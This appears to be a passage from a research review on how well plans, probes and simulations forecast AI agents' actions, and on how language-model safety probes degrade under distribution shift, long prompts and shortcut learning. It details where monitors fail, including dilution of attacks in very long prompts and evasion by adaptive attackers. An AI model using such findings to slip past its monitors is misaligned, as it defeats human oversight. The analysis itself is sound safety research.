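The predicted outcomes barely distinguished successful plans from failed ones. Distance to the goal, computed on the image the arm really produced, separated the two with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) of 0.94. Computed on the predicted image, it had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 of 112 tasks, and in all 68 the real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. In one case the model predicted an open door and the door stayed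 half open. As with the delivery robot, intent accuracy was perfect and outcome accuracy was very poor, but here no one had changed the environment by shutting a door, and the tasks were among those in the model's training data.

A search four times as large found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference that chance could explain.

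Results on PushT, a simpler task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, show that the cause of failure depends on the model's accuracy. In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures there, the search missed a known solution that the model correctly rated above every plan the search had tried. A larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 of 96. On a separate set of PushT tasks, reducing the precision of the prediction network's stored numbers to 6 bits, with nothing else changed, raised the share of failures in which the model misjudged the plans from 22% to 80%.

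An overseer therefore can't take a favourable prediction as evidence that the plan will work. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes this point about low predicted distance to a goal. A small average prediction error doesn't show that the plan will work either. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) adds noise to the one variable that indicates which of two goals is active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the model's total prediction error did not distinguish those episodes from the others.

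### What limits the damage in MuZero

MuZero is less exposed to these errors than a planner that searches freely, partly because of its policy prior. To test the prior's role, He et al. gave every action an equal prior. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that the results would reflect the model itself. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true rules.

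With the prior restored, search improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the sequences that search explored under the prior's guidance had smaller value errors, probably because the prior imitates the agent's past choices and the model has data about those. The experiment shows that the learned model can't support an open-ended search alone. It doesn't show that normal MuZero's search would collapse without the prior, because normal MuZero would still have its learned value estimates.

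Robotics researchers now restrict planners in a similar way. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples candidate plans around the existing policy's actions, so it exploits model errors less, though it still does so. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) redefines the actions so that an unmodified planner starts its search where the model has training data.

The restriction can fail under distribution shift because the prior is a network output fitted to past behaviour, much like a probe. In an unfamiliar state, it may favour actions whose results the model cannot predict.

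MuZero's search also averages many value estimates before comparing actions. If each $Q$ in the ten-plan example were the mean of 25 independent estimates, its error would have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the best of the ten would look worth about 0.3 instead of 1.5. Guei and colleagues found this effect in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 predicted steps were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the values were consistently wrong in the same direction. Their measure compares values computed from rolled-out states with values computed from real observations, so it misses any error the two share.

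The benefit of longer searches also varies by game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, its scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move, which they attribute to a less accurate model. Guei and colleagues used smaller networks and found that scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

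### Unfamiliar levels, goals and colours

Two years before He and colleagues tested unfamiliar actions in familiar games, Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on unfamiliar levels. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Levels in training | Score in training | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
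| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The rows for 10 and 100 levels each come from a single training run. The training scores hardly differ, so they don't predict how the agent will perform outside training.

This generalisation gap measures the agent's performance, not the accuracy of its plan readout. If the predicted values fell along with the scores on new levels, the readout correctly predicted poor play, but if they stayed high, it was wrong and nothing in its output signalled the error. We can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

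Other results from the same experiments do suggest that the model is part of the problem. With 500 training levels, training MuZero to reconstruct the screen from its latent states raised its score on unseen levels from 0.50 to 0.57, and training it to predict its own future latent states raised the score to 0.64. In the game Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on unseen levels, compared with 0.69 for a similar agent that did not plan. Anand and colleagues attribute results like this to compounding model errors. But MuZero scored only 0.33 on Fruitbot's training levels, so its low score was not caused by the levels being new.

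New goals caused a larger drop. MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at ten robot-arm tasks used in training but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. Anand and colleagues suggest as one explanation that the model over-represents features that mattered for the old rewards. This risk is inherent in value equivalence, which lets a model leave out anything that doesn't affect the training reward, even if it matters for a different one.

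Newer planners also fail under much milder changes. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of the PushT task and tested planning with three learned world models. The table shows how often planning succeeded.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
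| Shape of the pusher | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

Recolouring the background doesn't change the physics, so the most likely explanation is that the encoder maps the recoloured image to the wrong latent state. DINO-WM's performance fell the least, but it also started from the lowest performance. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was only weakly related to whether a plan succeeded, which makes it an unreliable warning of failure.

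## Plans compared with activations in four Sokoban agents

MuZero replans before every move, so only an experiment can show how well its plans predict its later moves, and whether those plans are more predictive than the activations of an agent without a planner. Chung and colleagues ran such an experiment on four Sokoban agents. It appears to be the closest published comparison of the two readouts, but it did not test a frozen readout under changed conditions.

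### The agents

Two of the four are MuZero and DRC, and the other two are called Thinker and IMPALA.

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, built an agent that learns how to plan. MuZero's search procedure is handwritten, whereas Thinker's network decides for itself how to use the world model. Before each real move, it takes 19 steps in the model. At each step the network picks an action to try and decides whether to jump back to the present position, which it must do once a sequence reaches the maximum depth of five. On the twentieth step it picks the real move. The program also gives the network a summary of the sequences it has tried, including their predicted returns:

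$$g = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat r_n + \gamma^{n+1} \hat v_n$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward for reaching the $k$-th state of the sequence (state 0 is the present), $\hat v_n$ is the predicted value of the last state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Only real moves earn reward, so steps in the model increase reward only if they lead to better real moves.

After 50 million frames, Thinker solved about 95% of Sokoban levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. In one example, the agent tried four sequences in its world model that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves.

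MuZero chooses its next move from the visit counts in its search tree, but Thinker's network could in principle ignore everything it tried in the model. Thinker learns the link between its simulated moves and its real ones, so a plan readout from Thinker has a weaker guarantee than one from MuZero. The readout could fail under distribution shift for the same reason a probe could.

IMPALA has no world model at all. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed it for fast training on many machines. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. By the time the experience arrives, the learner's policy $\pi$ has moved on from the copy's policy $\mu$, so the learner weights each action by

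$$\rho = \min\!\left(\bar\rho,\; \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is a cap. If the copy took an action with probability 0.6 and the learner would now take it with probability 0.3, the weight is 0.5. The trained network outputs a probability for each action it could take now and an estimate of future reward. Neither output mentions later actions. Chung and colleagues also left out the network's memory, so their IMPALA agent starts afresh from the board at every move.

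They then chose something to read from each agent:

| Agent | Planner | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Handwritten tree search | Most visited path in the search tree |
| Thinker | Learned | All sequences tried in the world model |
| DRC | None | Activations in the network's memory |
| IMPALA | None | Activations of the last convolutional layer |

The agents probably differed a lot in skill. Chung and colleagues trained each one on 25 million transitions (one move and its result). In the *Thinker* paper's comparison at 20 million frames, Thinker solved 88% of levels, DRC 80%, and the remaining agents, including MuZero and IMPALA, at most 21%. Chung and colleagues' study gave MuZero a better world model than the *Thinker* paper did, so its MuZero agent may have been stronger.

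### Naming the next five actions

For each agent, the researchers recorded up to 50,000 further transitions and trained a predictor on them to output the agent's next five actions. The agents always took their most probable action, which removed one source of randomness. The predictor received the current board and action, plus the plan or activations listed above. It uses a convolutional network to process the boards and a three-layer transformer to combine the results with the other inputs, and it is much bigger than the 160-weight probes of Bush and colleagues. A baseline predictor received only the current board and action.

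A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 training transitions, the baseline predicted MuZero's next five actions correctly 40% of the time, and access to the plan raised this to 87%. If the five actions were independent and equally predictable, those figures would correspond to 83% and 97% per action. So although MuZero replanned at every move, its plan was still a good guide to its next five actions, at least in familiar conditions.

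Thinker's plans raised accuracy by a similar amount. That suggests its real moves depended closely on its simulated ones, even though only training had connected them.

Activations helped less than plans did. Chung and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate for both DRC and IMPALA in the paper, but as minimal for IMPALA in their conference slides. They suggest that the activations might contain a plan, or might simply present the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is more likely for IMPALA because it has no memory. Its activations can be computed entirely from the board and the network's weights, so they can help only by sparing the predictor some of that computation.

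Later results from Bush and colleagues support the first explanation for DRC and suggest why the improvement was only moderate. Their probes found routes in the memory, but linear probes that predicted the action a given number of steps ahead beat a baseline only slightly, even when fitted to a whole layer with 10,240 weights. The memory usually doesn't show which of the planned paths the agent will take first, so a predictor of the next five actions has to infer that order, whereas MuZero's plan lists the actions in order.

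Reading action sequences from a language model's activations is hard too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) fitted probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a navigation task with four possible actions. The best probe, which had two layers, predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning. For sequences of five or more actions, activations from before the reasoning were easier to decode than those from after it.

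### Predicting whether the agent will step on a tile

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty tile blue and tested whether a predictor could forecast if the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game or the reward.

Plans significantly improved these forecasts for MuZero and Thinker, but activations did not improve them for DRC or IMPALA. The researchers explain that the agent may leave the blue tile out of its activations because the tile doesn't affect the reward. A world model, however, can be trained to represent whatever its designers choose. A model trained to predict the whole scene would be useful if an overseer cared about something that the reward function omits, such as a vase in the robot's path.

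That advantage depends on how the world model was trained. Ordinary MuZero wouldn't have it, because its model is value-equivalent. The researchers replaced that model with Thinker's, which predicts the board itself, and added a penalty for the squared difference between the predicted and true boards. They did this partly so that the predictions would include features like the blue tile, and found that it didn't make the agents play worse.

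Chung and colleagues' explanation of why activations failed is also incomplete. The predictor received the current board, including the blue tile, along with the activations, so it only needed to learn the agent's route from the activations and check whether the route crossed the tile. The routes that Bush and colleagues decoded contain most of this information, though they may not show clearly whether the agent will reach the tile within five steps. Chung and colleagues' DRC agent may also have had less developed routes, or 50,000 transitions may have been too few for the predictor to learn how to combine the route with the tile. Their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from their explanation.

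### Simulating the agent in a separate world model

An engineer can also forecast the behavior of an agent without a planner by training a separate world model, placing the agent in it, and recording what it does. This is a third kind of readout, alongside probes and plans. Chung and colleagues compare it to watching an animal in a "matrix-like environment" instead of recording its neural activity.

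At each of the simulation's five steps, the agent's own policy picked an action for the current board and the world model predicted the next board. Both networks were deterministic, so a single run was enough. The predictor then received the simulated sequence as an extra input.

For DRC and IMPALA, the simulation predicted both actions and the blue tile more accurately than either their own activations or the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The method would always be right with a perfect model and no randomness. Sokoban's rules are simple and the learned model was nearly perfect, so the agent behaved in the simulation almost exactly as in the game.

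Simulation depends heavily on the separate model. If that model is wrong, the simulated agent sees a board that the real agent will never see, and its response to that board may be unrelated to what the real agent does. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. Those agents plan five steps ahead at every step, so a five-step simulation would have needed a model that can predict ten steps.

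### Three settings with worse world models

To find out how much the quality of the model matters, Chung and colleagues repeated the experiments in three settings where an accurate model is hard to learn:

- **Small model.** They reduced the number of channels in the model's recurrent block from 128 to 32.
- **Dropped actions.** The game replaced the agent's action with "do nothing" 25% of the time. The world model predicts only one result for each action, so it can't represent this.
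- **Noisy position.** The game displayed the character at a random position within one step of its true location. The model saw only the current display and couldn't know where the character really was.

Predictors that read the plans of MuZero and Thinker generally lost less accuracy at predicting actions than predictors that used simulation for DRC and IMPALA. The researchers suggest that planning can still work with a poor model because the search needs good rewards and values, not correct boards. A simulated agent, by contrast, may receive boards unlike any it saw in training. Simulation started from a higher accuracy, though, so the smaller fall doesn't by itself mean that plans gave better forecasts.

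For the blue tile, plans held up better in some cases and simulation in others. Chung and colleagues suspect that the poor model often got the event itself wrong, in which case knowing the agent's actions wouldn't help.

This is roughly the pattern to expect from the difference between intent accuracy, measured here by naming the next five actions, and outcome accuracy, measured by predicting the blue tile. In normal Sokoban the two are closely linked, because the board and the five actions fully determine where the character goes. When each action has a 25% chance of being dropped, all five take effect only about 24% of the time ($0.75^5$). A forecast of the agent's commands can then be right while the forecast of its position is wrong, as with the delivery robot at the shut door.

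### Why the experiment doesn't settle which readout fails first

The researchers trained new agents, world models and predictors in each degraded setting, then tested them in that same setting, so the results show how well the readouts work in a difficult environment after training there. The experiments didn't test the distribution shift that matters to an overseer, in which a readout fitted in one environment is used in another.

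Adaptation may explain part of the planners' advantage. The researchers argue in their slides that planning agents can adjust to the faults of an imperfect model, while the other agents never trained with one. But a planner can only adjust to faults present during training. If the world changes afterwards, as it did for the delivery robot, the planner has had no more practice with the new faults than DRC or IMPALA.

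The plans also went through a trained predictor, so the 87% for MuZero is that predictor's accuracy, and the plan's own accuracy could be higher or lower. Like a probe, the predictor can fail without any visible sign. Comparing the first five actions in the search tree directly with the next five real actions would have measured the plan readout more cleanly, without any fitting.

In the degraded settings, the researchers compared plans with simulation but not with activations, so those results can't support the claim that plans are more robust than probes. The evidence is also thin because it comes from one game, with three trained agents per algorithm in the normal setting and only one in each degraded setting.

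A better experiment would reuse the agents and predictors from normal Sokoban unchanged, drop a quarter of the actions, and score the forecasts again. When the game drops a move, the agent will often try it again, so the real sequence may fall one step behind the forecast. This error could affect both predictors that read plans and predictors that read activations, and comparing their scores would show which type loses more.

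No later study appears to have frozen both readouts and then changed the environment, but some have tested one of the two. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) kept a planner based on DINO-WM frozen and changed the conditions of the PushT task. The planner's success rate fell from 78% to 54% under one set of changes and to 22% under another. These figures measure the planner's performance, not the accuracy of its readout. *FARM* (2026) applies a small frozen readout of a robot world model's internal states to new policies, robots and visual conditions, but the readout predicts failure rather than the next actions.

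Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, examined plans and activations under the same increase in problem size. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google language model, to write plans for stacking blocks. The training problems had three to five blocks and the new ones six to ten. A version trained on a conventional solver's plans reached the goal in almost all familiar problems, but in only 59% of problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. Linear probes that detect whether an action is legal still scored well on the larger problems.

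This is limited evidence that the activations stayed informative after the plans had failed. A language model writes the plans as text, without search or a separate world model, and the probes detect whether an action is allowed, not whether the model will take it. Emami and colleagues also probed only plans in which every action was legal. With ten blocks, the solver-trained version produced such plans only 10% of the time, so the probes' scores leave out most of the cases in which planning broke down. It is also unclear whether the researchers kept the original probes or fitted new ones to the larger problems.

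## Safety probes on language models given unfamiliar inputs

Bush and colleagues published pictures of their probes on unfamiliar Sokoban levels, but no scores. Many scores are available for language models, because AI companies want probes that flag dangerous requests and researchers have published many collections of such requests. Researchers can easily fit a probe on one collection and test it unchanged on another. These probes classify requests, not actions, so they provide limited evidence about agents. But they show how far a frozen probe's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar requests while its scores on familiar data stay nearly perfect.

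### From 99% accuracy to none

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe classified a prompt as malicious or harmless from the last layer's activations at the prompt's last token. They fitted each probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate.

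They then tested the same probes on three datasets not used to fit them. Dolly contains only harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious ones. The table gives the results for three of the seven models, with accuracy on Dolly converted into the share of harmless requests flagged.

| Model | Malicious prompts used in fitting | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
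|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

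No probe on any of the seven models flagged more than 30.5% of HarmBench or 43.4% of AdvBench. Detection was no better on larger models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the better of the two probes caught 13.0% of HarmBench and 16.7% of AdvBench.

Three of the models classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts correctly when asked in words whether a request was safe. These models could therefore compute the relevant information from the prompts, but the frozen probes failed to extract it.

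### Wording instead of harm

A likely explanation is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that accompanied the label in its training data but isn't what the label means. A probe that detects the delivery robot's position in the workshop instead of its next move has learned a shortcut. If all the malicious prompts in a collection ask for instructions in the same style, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that style.

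Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with several controls. They first replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases in the prompt and uses nothing from the language model. On familiar data, it was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to pass the familiar test, so a high score there is no evidence that a probe detects harm. But the classifier's result doesn't prove that the probes used vocabulary.

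In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts with harmless content in the same grammatical form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes fitted on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites, depending on the model and the datasets. GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, so the rewrites may be odder than ordinary harmless requests and closer to the malicious ones.

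GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites so that they no longer had the form of the malicious prompts. The probes classified 83% to 100% of these paraphrases correctly, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the probes depend on form. But similar probes also classified most of HarmBench as harmless, so the probes may classify any prompt as harmless if it doesn't resemble the malicious prompts used in fitting. The high accuracy on the paraphrases would then reflect the same failure as the low accuracy on HarmBench, and the probes would be right only because the paraphrases happened to be harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts as well would have tested this.

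Individual words also affect the probes' results. The XSTest dataset includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Changing the probe made little difference. Probes on the first and middle layers also did badly on AdvBench, as did probes on models without safety training. On one of the Gemma models, logistic regression and small neural network probes still classified only 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites correctly.

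### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

A probe that catches 0% of attacks may have failed in one of two ways. It may still score attacks higher than harmless requests, but all the scores have shifted below the threshold $\tau$. An engineer could then fix the probe by using a few labelled examples to choose a lower $\tau$. Alternatively, the probe may no longer rank attacks above harmless requests, in which case no threshold will separate them.

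Accuracy on HarmBench can't distinguish these cases, because the set contains only attacks and the figure is just the share that fell above the threshold. Comparing it with Dolly does give some information. Suppose a probe flags a share $t$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the harmless requests. In a random pair with one of each, the attack certainly scores higher if the probe flagged only the attack, and certainly lower if it flagged only the harmless request. The AUROC, which is the chance that the attack scores higher, must therefore satisfy

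$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

For Gemma 3 27B fitted with ForbiddenQuestions, $t = 0$ and $f = 0.102$, so the AUROC could be anything from 0 to 0.90. The minimum share of pairs of an attack and a harmless request that must be in the wrong order ranges from 5% to 17% across the 14 combinations of model and fitting data. In nine of the 14, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. A misplaced threshold alone can't cause this, because if every attack outscored every harmless request, any threshold low enough to flag a harmless request would also flag every attack. The probe therefore lost some of its ability to rank attacks above harmless requests, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

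Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset into both the fitting and test data, gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Llama 3.1 8B. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset with a probe fitted only on the others, the AUROC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912. At the default threshold of 0.5, these probes flagged 42.8% of HarmBench and 6.8% of the harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes caught less of HarmBench on the same model (7.5% and 29.0%), perhaps because their fitting data were far less varied.

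A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), measured ranking on HarmBench separately by comparing each malicious dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. A similar probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC that flags 6.8% of harmless prompts will catch about 40% of attacks. This is close to the 42.8% that Fomin observed, so the probe's reduced ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts can account for nearly all of the misses, without any misplaced threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of these attacks would make the probe flag about half of all harmless prompts. These estimates are rough because the two studies used slightly different probes and datasets.

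### Why the shortcuts are hard to remove

Combining many datasets creates another shortcut. Eleven of the 17 test datasets in Fomin's experiment (two of the original 18 were merged for testing) are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. The Enron emails, for instance, are all harmless. A separate linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. However, datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps between ordinary and left-out testing, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the gaps.

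To look for shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A linear probe on these features gives each one a weight $w_j$. Fomin refitted the probe with each dataset $i$ left out, obtaining new weights $w_j^{(-i)}$, and computed

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If $r_j$ is near 1, the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If it is near 0 or negative, the feature's weight depends on a single dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama counted as shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma 3 27B. The share of shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

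Deleting the 14 features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. This weakens the case that these particular shortcut features cause the gap, so Fomin doesn't claim that they do. The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiment, which shows that the probes respond to form but doesn't identify the features they use.

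Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The worst of them removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on another. Fomin's explanation is that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one kind of information also removes some of the other.

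Fomin also could not have predicted which datasets the probes would handle poorly. InjecAgent contains simulated tool outputs with instructions meant to hijack an agent. A probe trained without this dataset flagged 98.9% of it on Llama 3.1 8B and 0% on Qwen 3.5 2B. Reading the activations at a later token on Llama raised the share of HarmBench caught from 43% to 65%, but lowered the share caught in an email-based collection from 71% to 29%.

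### Dilution in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues fitted their probes for Gemini only on short prompts, but the long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of software code. The linear probe that averages over all tokens caught most of the short attacks but almost none of the long ones.

The arithmetic of averaging explains most of this. Suppose 200 tokens describe an attack and score +5 each, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the mean is

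$$\frac{200 \times 5 - (n - 200)}{n} = \frac{1200}{n} - 1$$

At 1,000 tokens the average score is +0.2, and a threshold of 0 catches the attack. At 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9987, compared with −1 for a prompt without an attack. A threshold of −0.999 would separate the two only if every harmless prompt averaged −1 to three decimal places. Real code varies far more than that between prompts, so averaging misplaces the threshold and also stops the probe from reliably ranking attacks above harmless prompts.

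An attention probe uses a weighted average, in which tokens that look relevant count for more:

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ holds the activations at token $j$ after a small neural network transforms them, $v$ converts them into a score, and $q$ determines how much weight the token gets. Kramár and colleagues add up several such averages, called heads. Suppose each attack token in the example gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary one. The score is then about +4.8 at 1,000 tokens, but still falls to −0.8 at 900,000, because the 899,800 ordinary tokens together have far more weight than the 200 attack tokens. The real attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

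Averaging can be avoided altogether by taking the highest score of any token. An attack then scores +5 however long the prompt is, but a harmless prompt gets more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Two probes of this type caught every long attack but flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts, while others flagged less than 8%.

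Kramár and colleagues selected a probe for further experiments that is a compromise between averaging token scores and taking their maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives a window average of −0.4, which is below a threshold of 0. A 200-token attack with every token at +5 gives many windows an average of +5. Adding text around a window doesn't change its average.

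| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, fitted with long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in fitting, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum throughout, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

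All six probes miss between 8% and 14% of short attacks, so these results don't indicate how each probe performs on long ones. The researchers set each threshold using validation data that also contained no long prompts. On a separate group of public datasets whose test prompts resembled the fitting data, the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs, so an engineer who chose a probe by its score on familiar inputs could easily have picked it.

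The attention probe's failure on long prompts looks more like a misplaced threshold than the HarmBench failures do. The probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so its threshold could have been lower for prompts of that length. In another setting, which put less weight on missed attacks and so favoured higher thresholds, the probe missed 92.2% of long attacks and again flagged no long harmless prompts. The main setting therefore caught a few more long attacks without flagging any long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues give no AUROC for long inputs, so we don't know how many more attacks a still lower threshold would have caught.

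Adding long prompts to the fitting data solved the problem more directly, but training then took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe came close without being fitted on any long prompts. The difference between missing 3.0% and 1.3% of attacks is only a handful of prompts, since at most 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those whose underlying request also appeared in the short fitting data. The long prompts also all combined a request with software repositories. Long conversations or legal documents might produce stray high scores at a different rate.

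### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes cost little to run, but a language model that reads the prompt is usually more adaptable, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and lets a language model decide the rest. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors, weighted by importance, than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

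A cascade helps with distribution shift only if the unfamiliar prompts score between the thresholds. The long attack in the averaging example scores −0.9987, practically the same as harmless code. Any cascade that saves compute by accepting most ordinary code on the probe's score alone would accept this attack too. Kramár and colleagues ran their cascade with the rolling-window probe, which has largely fixed the length problem, so their results don't cover this case. The language model can also fail on long prompts. Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

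People who try to evade these monitors often succeed. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes that kept working

Several papers from 2026 report frozen probes that stayed useful in new conditions. The most ambitious changes the whole language model underneath the probe. A normal probe can't survive this, because the hundredth activation in one model has nothing to do with the hundredth in another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around the problem by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example prompts, called anchors. For anchor $a_i$ and input $x$, the probe receives the angle

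$$R_i(x) = \arccos \frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(a_i) \rVert}$$

where $g$ lists the activations from all layers. The angle to the twelfth anchor means the same thing in every model, namely how similar that model's activations for the input are to its activations for that prompt. To move the probe to a new model, an engineer only has to run the anchors through it, with no labels and no refitting.

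Bakker and Louizos tested such probes on trivia questions, unsafe responses and mathematics problems. As a measure of success they compared how far above chance the AUROC was before and after the move:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{new model}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{same model}} - 0.5}$$

The denominator here comes from an anchored probe fitted on the new model itself, and the average ratio was at least 85% for every type of task. One task, predicting which option the model was about to pick on a multiple-choice question, is close to reading an agent's intent. Transferred probes did this with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher, although they predicted only a single choice immediately before the model made it.

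Anchors helped less when the type of data changed. With the model fixed, a probe using anchors had an AUROC of 0.75 when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, compared with 0.63 for a normal probe. For unsafe responses, both types of probe had an AUROC of about 0.78. When both the model and the dataset changed, the AUROC of an unsafe-response probe fell to 0.65 in one direction of transfer and 0.80 in the other.

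A frozen probe for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem failed when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. A new probe fitted on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was still in the activations. Changing the frozen probe's threshold wouldn't have helped, because its ranking was almost useless. For unsafe responses to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, AUROC was 0.63 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS, with wide error margins because these models rarely gave unsafe responses. The share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell more than AUROC did, so AUROC alone understates the loss of performance in use.

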